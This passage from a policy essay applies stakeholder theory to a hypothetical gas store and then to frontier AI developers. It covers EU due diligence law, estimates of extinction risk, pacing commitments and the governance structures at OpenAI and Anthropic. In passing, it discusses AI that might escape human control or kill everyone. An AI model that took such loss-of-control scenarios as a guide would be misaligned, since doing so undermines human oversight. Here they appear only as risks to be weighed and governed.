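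Legislators wrote the statutes with takeovers particularly in mind. According to a research summary on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, the reasoning was that the contracts of employees, customers and suppliers may not protect them well enough when somebody buys the company. Directors negotiating the sale could therefore ask the buyer to protect them, for example by promising to keep a factory open.

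In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2022), the law scholars Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita examined whether directors protected stakeholders other than shareholders. They studied more than 100 sales to private equity firms in states with constituency statutes, because such sales often put stakeholders at risk. Corporate leaders obtained gains for shareholders, executives and directors, but in most cases they negotiated no protection for anyone else. The protections included in a small minority of deals were generally cosmetic.

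This is fairly strong evidence that permission alone changes little when a company is for sale, but weaker evidence about the gas store. Directors who sell a company are often about to leave it and may own shares that rise with the sale price, so they have unusually good reasons to think about money. The gas firm's directors will have to live with the consequences of their decision, and some of them live near the store. On the other hand, the groups in the study had much closer ties to the companies than the villagers have to the gas firm. If directors did not bargain for their own employees, it would be surprising if they used the same freedom to protect strangers abroad.

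Public promises may not help much either. JD Supra describes a case study in which Bebchuk, Kastiel and Anna Toniolo accuse Twitter's leaders of disregarding stakeholders in the company's sale to Elon Musk, after years of professing commitment to them. They argue that the leaders could fulfil their fiduciary duties only by going against what Twitter had said it stood for, and don't claim that the leaders breached those duties.

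### Companies that must balance

Delaware also lets founders form a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. The statute, as Laster quotes it, requires its directors to balance that benefit, the shareholders' financial return, and the interests of "those materially affected by the corporation's conduct".

Of the company laws discussed here, the law on public benefit corporations comes closest to the stakeholder model with a broad boundary. People don't need to work for the firm, trade with it or live in the same country to count. If the gas firm were a public benefit corporation, its director could openly vote for the safer design because of the danger to the town and the village.

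The word "affected" may not cover people who face a risk but may never suffer harm. It would be strange if directors could ignore 20,000 people until the gas reached them, so a sensible board would consider their interests. But the statute doesn't specify how much weight each interest gets, so the board could still decide that a 1 in 10,000 chance of a release was worth accepting for $1 million a year. Weighing people's safety against other interests carries this danger, and a constraint might protect them better.

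The people the company affects also can't enforce the duty, because the statute gives them no right to sue. Directors owe them no duty merely because the company affects them. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares between them. If the gas firm's shares were worth $400 million, a 2% holding would cost $8 million. The 20,000 townspeople could buy that holding together for $400 each, but they would then be suing as the firm's owners. The villagers might not be able to afford a 2% holding.

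One argument for the restriction is that if anyone affected could sue, the rival might go to court every time the gas firm cut its prices, and directors would spend much of their time defending decisions that helped one group and disappointed another. But the restriction also means that a company can have a legal duty to consider people who cannot enforce that duty.

### A law that defines stakeholders

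The laws described above concern what directors should aim for. The European Union instead requires large companies to look for the harm they might cause and to consult the people they might harm.

The idea comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles are not legally binding, but they call on companies of every size to respect human rights and to carry out due diligence, which means finding out how their activities could harm people, acting on what they find and checking whether the action worked. Companies should look for risks to people as well as to themselves, and consult those they might affect. Under these principles, the gas firm should consider the villagers because it could violate their rights, even if they have no relationship with it.

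In 2024 the EU turned much of this into law for large companies with *Directive (EU) 2024/1760*. It defined stakeholders to include employees, trade unions, consumers, human rights institutions and environmental organisations, along with other individuals, groups, communities or entities "whose rights or interests are or could be affected" by the company, its subsidiaries or its business partners.

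This is very close to Freeman's broad definition, but it leaves out people who can affect the firm and cannot be affected by it. The words "could be" also cover people who are only at risk, so the townspeople and the villagers would be stakeholders even if the store never leaked. Children not yet born are a harder case, because it is unclear whether "individuals" includes people who do not yet exist.

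A stakeholder under the directive has different claims from an employee under the stakeholder model. The company must identify harm to human rights or the environment, take reasonable steps to prevent it, and remedy any harm it still causes, but it doesn't have to aim at the stakeholder's welfare. It must also give the people it consults relevant information, and explain in writing if it refuses a request for more. A townswoman could ask what was in the tanks, although the firm could withhold trade secrets.

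Companies that can't deal with every danger at once must put the most severe and likely ones first. A release from the gas store would be extremely severe but very unlikely. The directive has no formula for combining severity and likelihood, so a board would still need something like the rules in the previous section. The townspeople can object to the cheaper design during consultation, but they can't veto it.

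### The 2026 amendment

The EU cut the directive back before any company had to comply with it. According to EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026), the amendment received its final approval on 24 February 2026. *Directive (EU) 2026/470*, often called the Omnibus, gives member states until July 2028 to write the revised rules into national law, and companies must follow them from July 2029. These are some of the main changes:

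| | 2024 directive | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover |
| Foreign companies covered | More than €450 million in EU turnover | More than €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
| Outsiders who count | Consumers and any others who are or could be affected, including groups and organisations | Individuals and communities who are or could be directly affected |
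| Stages with consultation | Five | Three |
| Liability to victims | An EU-wide rule | National law |
| Upper limit on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Routine reviews | Every year | Every five years |

The new definition no longer names consumers, human rights and environmental institutions, or environmental organisations. The change may affect consumers less than it appears to, since someone whom a product could directly injure is still covered as an individual. Environmental organisations lose more, because companies no longer have to consult them as stakeholders in their own right, though the organisations can still represent affected people and submit complaints about environmental damage.

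The word "directly" is also new. It should make no difference for the townspeople or the villagers, because the gas would reach them straight from the tanks. The amendment's preamble gives the example of people living near a business partner's plant who suffer directly from its pollution. It is less clear whether a farmer in the Andes is "directly" affected by a German power company's emissions.

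Companies must still consult stakeholders when they look for possible harm, plan how to deal with it and decide on remedies. They no longer have to when they choose monitoring indicators or decide whether to suspend business with a partner. Suppose a large fertiliser company buys chemicals from the gas firm and thinks about stopping because the store is so dangerous. The gas firm's workers could lose their jobs if it did. The fertiliser company must consider whether suspending purchases would do more harm than good, but it doesn't have to consult the workers.

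The change in liability could matter most to the villagers. The 2024 directive required every member state to let victims claim damages for harm that a company intentionally or negligently failed to prevent. It also required them to let trade unions and campaign groups bring claims for victims, and to apply the EU rules even when a foreign country's law would normally govern the case. The amendment removes all three requirements. If a national law makes the company liable, victims still have a right to full compensation. But if the village is outside the EU, a court might apply local law, which may offer much less. Member states can prevent this, so victims' prospects may vary between them.

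### Simpler rules or weaker ones

The preamble to the EU's 2026 directive gives the reasons for the changes. An earlier report on European competitiveness had called the due diligence rules "a major source of regulatory burden". According to the preamble, the largest companies have the most influence over their suppliers, do the most harm and can best afford the work. Other concerns were that small suppliers had to answer large customers' requests for information and that companies might face different rules in each country. The reason given for the change to liability is that countries have their own legal traditions.

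Some of this is persuasive. Consulting an environmental group about monitoring indicators is unlikely to prevent many disasters, and a company that must consult everyone may not listen carefully. According to the preamble, due diligence also adds to other laws, such as those on hazardous materials and building near dangerous sites. A competent safety inspector probably protects a town beside a gas storage site more than a consultation does.

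Nele Meyer, director of the European Coalition for Corporate Justice, a network of campaign groups, said in a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that governments had "capitulated to foreign political interference and corporate lobbying". If she is right, companies helped shape a law meant to restrain them, which is what Strine worries about. The centre's account, *EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD)* (2026), describes a "massive rollback" but still calls the amended directive a landmark for corporate accountability. Both descriptions seem fair, because the EU had no general law of this kind before 2024.

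The higher thresholds are harder to defend than the shorter list of consultations. The largest companies may do the most harm in total, but a small one can endanger a whole town. The gas firm, with assets of $400 million, probably falls far below the new turnover threshold. The threat of liability also does little to restrain a firm with so little money. The directive might still reach it through a large customer, which would have to look into serious dangers at its suppliers. But the customer may ask a supplier with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only if it can't reasonably get that information elsewhere, and someone would first have to suspect a danger.

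## Frontier AI developers and risks that reach everyone

Unlike the gas firm, frontier AI developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) may be unable to map the people they might kill, because the worst danger people fear from their work would reach everyone. Some of the people who fear this danger run these companies or work for them.

### What the percentages cover

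In September 2025 an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, for his "p(doom)", which usually means the probability that AI destroys humanity. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he said he hated the term, but put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% and "really, really well" at 75%. He gave no time limit, and "really, really badly" could include a permanent dictatorship or a plague that killed one person in ten, as well as human extinction.

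Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. In a September 2026 post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he gave a narrower estimate, putting the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the estimate is his own, not the company's, and that he later described the risk from current models as low.

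Gold (2026) objects to such numbers in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, arguing that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one, so most people will mistake a safety researcher's hunch for an expert estimate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab. Forecasters in one tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at only about 3%.

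Gold has a point, but it counts just as much against a confident estimate of 0.1%. And the lower figure is still high by the standards of the chemical industry. If we spread Hubinger's 10% evenly over the decade, each person on earth faces a risk of about 1 in 100 a year. That is a hundred times the limit above which HSE, the British safety regulator, normally calls a risk to the public unacceptable. The forecasters' 3% works out at about 4 in 10,000 a year, four times the limit. (HSE applies the limit to each plant, though, so if ten developers shared that risk equally, each of them would pass.)

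### How much risk to accept, and who agreed to it

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI developers to a reckless taxi driver. In his example, you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5. Far more lives were at stake, and Altman had no reliable estimate of the odds and had asked almost none of the people concerned.

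Häggström thinks all these differences strengthen Altman's duty to hold back. He also mentions that GPT-5 could do much more good than saving five minutes, a difference that surely weakens that duty.

Nobody can demand zero risk, since even crossing a street might set off a chain of events that ends in a world war. So there must be some highest acceptable probability. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls it a person's "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%. If the chance of extinction from AI development were lower than that, he would not consider it reason enough to stop, because humanity faces many other threats that AI might save us from. Häggström doesn't give his own number but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. He says developers should have to show the risk is small before they release anything.

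He also warns against applying a figure like Aaronson's to each new model. If each release carried a 2% chance of human extinction, the cumulative chance would exceed 50% after 35 releases, and several companies are releasing models.

Multiplying odds by deaths doesn't settle where the line should go. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people means 8,000 deaths on average. Häggström takes that very seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny chances by enormous losses can justify almost anything. HSE's approach gives no clear answer either. Scaling its limit for accidents with many deaths up to the whole human race, the way we did for the gas store, gives 1 in 800 billion a year, far stricter than its limit of 1 in 10,000 for each person. A 10% risk is above all of these lines, though, so the choice between them hardly matters.

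Consent is no easier to get than it was for the gas store, and Häggström accepts Hansson's point that giving everyone a veto would stop nearly everything. He asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Such a vote would be much better than nothing, but Americans would be voting on a danger to Peruvians, the same problem the village had with the gas store's permit.

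### Lives lost by waiting

Holding back AI development could also kill people. Amodei's father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% three or four years later, according to Fortune (2025). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that not building it would deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

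If he is right about medicine and advanced AI would save 5 million lives a year, a year's delay would mean 5 million more deaths. To make up for that on average, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.06 percentage points. Cutting it from 10% to 9.9% would be more than enough. But if the whole risk is one in a million, even removing it completely would save only 8,000 lives on average, far fewer than the delay would lose. So the reply is strong against someone who thinks the danger is tiny, but weak against Hubinger and against Amodei himself, who now argues for slowing down.

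The delay's death toll might also be lower than 5 million. Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, argues that today's systems could drive years of innovation and growth even if work on more capable ones stopped. Hospitals, for example, could keep using the models they have.

### When everyone is inside the boundary

If a developer's models could kill everybody, Clarkson's test, Langtry's test and Freeman's broad definition all count all 8 billion people as stakeholders. Even the rival firm counts, since its staff would die too. Phillips complained that the term is empty if it covers everyone, and he seems to be right here, because a board can't favour stakeholders over other people when everyone is a stakeholder.

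The narrower relationship tests still separate people, but not usefully. They would count an American who pays for a chatbot as a stakeholder but exclude a farmer in Chad who has never used one, even though the same disaster would kill them both.

The people at risk from frontier AI don't meet Attas's condition that stakeholders form a limited group, because the risk reaches everyone. They do meet another of his conditions, that their claim be against the firm in particular, because only a handful of companies could build a system this dangerous. Everyone on earth could have the same claim against Anthropic without having it against their neighbours.

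A constraint such as a rule against endangering people works as well for 8 billion people as for 20,000, because nobody has to qualify for its protection. Boundaries on who counts as a stakeholder are still useful for a developer's smaller decisions. A developer planning a data centre that will take water from a river, for example, still has to work out who lives downstream.

### No exit and no compensation

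A villager near the gas store could move house, but nobody can move away from a superintelligent system or escape its effects by refusing to use it. Tests like Heugens and van Oosterhout's fail here because they depend on a voluntary arrangement. The inability to leave strengthens Maheshwari and Nyholm's account based on domination, though good regulation could still reduce the domination without making it possible to leave.

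Any account that permits a risk as long as the firm pays for the harm afterwards also fails, because extinction would leave no victims to pay, no courts and no company. Liability could work only by making firms pay for smaller accidents that happened first.

Developers can't pay people beforehand either. If a life is valued at $10 million, as it was for the gas store, compensating one person for a 1 in 100 yearly risk of death would cost $100,000 a year. For 8 billion people that comes to $800 trillion a year, several times what the world economy produces. The figure is crude, because people in poor countries have much less to spend on safety and nobody measures the value of a life by asking about risks this large, but no developer could pay anything close to it. If people are to get a fair share of the gain, as Hansson requires, it will have to come from AI itself.

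The Clarkson Centre's rule holds up better. It rules out risks that people would find patently unacceptable if they understood them. Developers could reply that many people would accept the risk for the sake of the benefits, but they would have to ask those people to find out whether that is true.

### People who may never exist

At present birth rates, well over a billion people will be born in the decade that Hubinger's estimate covers. Like the children who will grow up beside the gas store, they could be killed, and any account of stakeholders that includes future people at all can include them. Extinction would also prevent later generations from existing, and it is hard to say whom that would wrong.

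Clarkson's test begins with someone who bears a risk, Hansson's with someone who has a right, and contractualism with someone who could object. People who never exist fit none of these descriptions. These accounts can explain why killing everyone alive would be wrong, but they have no obvious way to count the loss of the generations that would have followed.

An account that adds up lives can include future people, but it may give them too much weight. Häggström cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10 million billion people could yet live on earth. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would then be worth 10,000 lives on average, so a board might in theory sacrifice thousands of living people for a reduction in risk too small to detect. Häggström has some sympathy with this way of counting, but he now thinks it is an impractical detour, because AI threatens people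 who are already alive. He is surely right for a board that believes anything like Hubinger's estimate.

Disasters short of extinction are simpler in this respect. If people permanently lost control of AI but survived, their grandchildren would exist and would have many grounds for complaint.

### Benefits that reach everyone too

The gas firm had nothing to offer the villagers in return for their risk. An AI developer can argue that its technology might also cure the people it endangers, which makes it harder to object that the firm is risking strangers' lives for its own profit. Hansson's criterion is harder to use against the developer too, because the people exposed might well gain overall, as it requires. Heath's approach also gives a less definite answer, because a developer could create enormous benefits for outsiders as well as dangers.

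People exposed to AI's risks can often answer, as the villagers could, that a safer course would bring them the same benefits. Slower development would delay cures, which is bad for people who are ill now but not for most people. The benefits could also be unequal in other ways. Anthropic's data from 2025 showed AI use spreading unevenly, with richer countries more likely to gain. A fair system would need more than a promise that everyone will eventually benefit.

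The ex ante version of contractualism does especially badly here. A patient might have a 50% chance of dying from a disease, which a treatment found by AI would cut to 5%. Even if developing that AI carries a 10% chance of killing everyone, going ahead lowers her chance of death from 50% to about 15%. It raises a healthy twenty-year-old woman's chance by 10 percentage points. The patient has far more to lose from a delay than the healthy woman has from going ahead, and on this view we compare individuals' stakes one against one, without adding them up. The view therefore implies that the developer should go ahead even if only one such patient exists and 8 billion people share the risk, which hardly anyone would accept.

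### One firm among several

The gas firm can make the town safe by buying the safer design, but an AI developer that holds back may only let its competitors get ahead. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in which they wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

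Competition among developers poses the biggest problem for accounts that judge a precaution by its effects. If rivals would build the same system a month later, one developer's restraint prevents very little expected harm, so continuing might not be negligent under the Hand formula. Every developer could pass this test even if their combined actions endangered everyone.

A constraint is harder to set aside on the grounds that someone else would do the same thing. A getaway driver isn't excused because the gang could have hired somebody else, and Häggström similarly says that explaining developers' behaviour doesn't excuse it. But if a careful company stops and a careless one takes its place, people could be in more danger than before. Young's model handles this better, because it asks companies that contribute to a danger to act together. A large developer also can't call its share too small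 to matter. RWE argued this in court in Hamm about its 0.38% of industrial emissions, but the argument is much weaker in a market with only a handful of leading developers.

In November 2026, Anthropic made a small unilateral attempt at restraint by delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

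Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The number is so small partly because of rivals and partly because Anthropic's own research continued during the delay.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into more capable ones. Lifland expects that such a wait, if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and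 found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's approach to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing down when you ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) judges that the car has slowed from 90 km/h to about 85.

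But the forecast of 2 to 3 days covers only when dangerous capabilities will arrive, not how safe they will be. If the gas firm opened its store six weeks late because it was fitting better valves, people would judge the delay by how much safer the valves made the store. Similarly, if Anthropic used its time to stop a criminal group from stealing the model, the benefit could be far greater than that of dangerous capabilities arriving a few days later.

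Other companies might also copy it. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and the rest feel pressure to adopt it. He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those employers almost always become more interested in those practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but thinks Anthropic's "top" is still woefully inadequate, and that the company encourages others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself.

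The example is weaker because outsiders can't check it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company had already told investors about the delay in October. In Fortune (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related complaint about earlier slowdowns and called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He seems right, because a rival that can't tell whether Anthropic really stopped has little reason to stop too. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk voiced support in October for an industry-wide slowdown. If they meant it, letting outsiders verify each company's pauses would be a good first step.

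### Who ought to act, and what large companies admit

It may still be possible to identify who should protect the people at risk, even if a stakeholder boundary can't usefully distinguish among them. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. The experts answered over three rounds and could revise their ratings after reading each other's reasons. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and held the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible, along with the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them.

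Saeri and colleagues used "responsible" to refer to who can deal with a risk, who should, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. Cappelen's assignment approach relied mostly on who can deal with the risk, and had trouble explaining why a firm should answer for its own tanks before anyone else's. Also considering whose failure to act would let the harm happen largely fixes that problem.

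The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no new measures, and gave five of them more than 10% even with practical safeguards. These figures resemble Hubinger's, but they cover much milder disasters, because a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion would count as a catastrophe. They are averages of the experts' beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes in the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%. Some of the experts may also have had commercial or political interests in the answers.

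A companion study, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), examined what companies say about the same 24 risks, using 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest companies by stock-market value and a random 100 from the next 900. Of the top 100, 32% acknowledged no AI risk, as did an estimated 62% of the top 1,000. Companies in the roles that experts held most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the danger that AI will pursue goals its makers didn't intend.

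The 15% figure is less damning than it looks, partly because the sample was based on stock-market values in December 2025. It therefore leaves out developers that were not then listed, including Anthropic, which are among the companies that talk most about misalignment. Companies can also manage a risk without mentioning it, and some that mention it may do nothing. Amodei acknowledges the danger more openly than almost anyone, and Anthropic continues to build more capable models.

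Requiring companies to report can still change what they do. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the law required them to publish the figures. Emissions are much easier to measure than misalignment, though.

### Boards or governments

The law professor Roberto Tallarita thinks company boards cannot handle catastrophic risk. He wrote *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023) just after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back within a week. Board Agenda quotes his conclusion that clever company structures "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". One of his reasons is that nobody has yet designed a structure that reliably withstands the profit motive. Another is that even a board devoted to safety would be too late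 to switch off an AI system that had become uncontrollable.

Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, also says that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026). Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then resigned from Anthropic with a public warning in September 2026, concluded that competition prevents any company from doing this work safely, according to the reporter Amrith Ramkumar in an interview carried by TPT, a public television station. Strine (2025), the former Delaware chief justice, defends the "enduring importance" of outside regulation of how companies use AI, and then considers what their internal governance could add.

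AI companies make the first decisions about a new model and know the most about it. A developer's staff use the model before anyone outside has seen it, and Häggström points out that even testing a model for danger means running it inside the company. A regulator can require a risk assessment, but the company's staff have to carry it out. Stanton reported at the end of November 2026 that American AI legislation had largely stalled, so for now company boards make many of the decisions.

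Tallarita accepts part of this. He thinks good corporate governance can help during a transition, and suggests, for example, that AI companies choose directors who see the risks differently from the developers. Governments could also narrow the gap in knowledge. Amodei proposes that independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, and that the government be able to block a dangerous model's training or internal use as well as its release. Lifland expects bitter arguments over such decisions, but still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own gains.

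So Tallarita is right about who should set the limit, if governments can agree on one. The American government answers to American voters, and Lifland thinks making the risk very small will probably require an international agreement, because a safe slowdown would take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. But directors would be wrong to take Tallarita's argument as permission to leave safety to somebody else. The gas firm's directors couldn't excuse a corroded valve by saying that safety was the regulator's job, especially if only they knew about it.

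### Could an AI system be a stakeholder?

*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility that AI systems could themselves be stakeholders in the companies that use them. They affect a company's objectives and are affected by them, so they meet Freeman's definition of a stakeholder. British law already requires directors to have regard to the environment, which isn't a person either. One theory of the firm also treats a company as a team whose directors should look after every member, and on that theory an AI system that does a worker's job might belong to the team. The article calls these ideas speculative.

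Meeting the broad definition proves very little, since a forklift truck also affects a warehouse's objectives and is affected by them. The article describes AI as non-sentient and suggests that an AI system's interest would lie in doing its assigned tasks well, with proper oversight and maintenance. But the company already wants these things for its own sake. Orts and Strudler left out the salt marsh because it had no interests of its own for a manager to weigh, and the same reason applies to the AI system.

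If an AI system could suffer, its claim would be more like the one Smart makes for animals. The 272 experts also rated risks to the welfare of AI systems, but their scale had no category for harm to an AI, and they found it hard to adapt the human rights category. Saeri and colleagues left the result out of their main comparison. Even if an AI system could suffer, a developer would need to list it a second time, among the possible causes of a disaster, where the gas firm put the saboteur and the corroded valve.

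## Who speaks for the people at risk

A shareholder who thinks the gas firm is reckless can vote against its directors or sell her shares, and a worker can resign. The townspeople and the villagers can do none of this, so someone else has to act for them.

Suppose a firm appoints a safety representative to speak for the people it puts at risk. If the managers choose her, they may pick someone who rarely complains. She can't object to a corroded valve unless she sees the inspection reports, and if all she can do is write a letter, the firm may leave the valve in place. If the managers can also dismiss her, she may not write the letter. So it helps to ask who appoints a representative, what they can see, what they can stop and who can remove them. The candidates to represent people endangered by frontier AI so far include a nonprofit, a trust, auditors and groups that go to court.

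### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In its 2018 charter, a public statement of principles, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but most people could not enforce that promise in court. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a Harvard Law Review article, explains that directors of a nonprofit owe their duties to its purposes, and that typically only the directors and the state's attorney general can sue to enforce those duties.

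When OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, it set up for-profit subsidiaries and sold stakes in them. Investors agreed to cap their profits at 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI advised them to think of the investment "in the spirit of a donation". The nonprofit's board stayed in charge of everything and chose its own successors.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board formally had about as much power as a representative can have, since investors could not remove it and it could dismiss the chief executive. But it could not run the company without the staff, many of whom held equity.

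Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, say that the directors endangered investors and also set back their own mission, because the researchers who cared most about safety eventually left to start possible competitors. They know of one earlier case. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. After boycotts, lawsuits and a fall of billions of dollars in its market value, Unilever gave the licensee the right to go on selling there for ever. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes that he and Reiter discuss.)

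Fried and Reiter call such directors "agents without principals" because they answer only to themselves. Most critics expect guardians of this kind to do too little, but Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much, and do it badly. Their warning is fair, but it rests on only two cases, and the OpenAI case is an imperfect test. Former directors have since testified that Altman misled them, so the dispute was partly about honesty. The staff might have reacted differently if the board had halted one dangerous model and explained why.

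### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it left the nonprofit in control. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the corporation's directors.

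According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), those directors must consider only the mission on safety and security questions, not shareholders' financial interests. At other companies of this kind, they could balance these interests. The rule comes close to a constraint, and it protects outsiders better than the ordinary statute does. But someone still has to decide which questions are about safety. Whether to release a chatbot before a rival does, for example, could look like a question about safety or about sales.

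The nonprofit also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all board meetings and must receive all information regularly given to directors. Under its agreement with OpenAI, the California Attorney General (2025) must receive 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's control or mission, or gives up its sole right to appoint the company's directors. The attorney general may hire experts to examine such a change at the nonprofit's expense.

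So the committee can see and stop a great deal, but its weakness is in who appoints it and who can remove it. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried says that Altman selected the current board himself and that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. The attorneys general required only that two directors, one of them Kolter, sit on the Foundation's board alone within a year. If the nonprofit ever has to overrule the company, most of its directors will be overruling a board they also sit on.

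Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the original plan, points out that the nonprofit is not the only one with the power to dismiss the company's directors. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit arguably did try to impose them in 2023, but it failed.

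### A trust with one share

Anthropic's founders could choose their structure from the start. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust of "financially disinterested" trustees. The trust holds a single Class T share, which earns no money but lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board.

Anthropic's board appointed the first five trustees. Since then, trustees have served one-year terms and elected their own successors. Four of the five seats were filled in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and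 Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

What the trustees can see is less clear. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the blogger loops (2026), examines the company's charter as it stood before the share sale and finds that Anthropic must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees cannot forbid those actions themselves. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the filing gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they cannot dismiss the chief executive either and would have to elect directors willing to do so.

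At the start of October, four of the board's seven seats were for directors elected by the trust, but one of those four had been vacant since May. The vacancy left the trust without a majority. It had three of the six sitting directors, and loops found that Amodei, as chief executive, would usually have the deciding vote in a tie.

The seven founders will decide most other shareholder votes, including those on shareholder proposals and on the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. They will jointly hold one Class F share with 50.1% of the votes. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and if they can't reach a majority, the share follows the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports that the share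 was not in the first confidential draft of the filing and was added in a later one.

### Who can overrule the trustees

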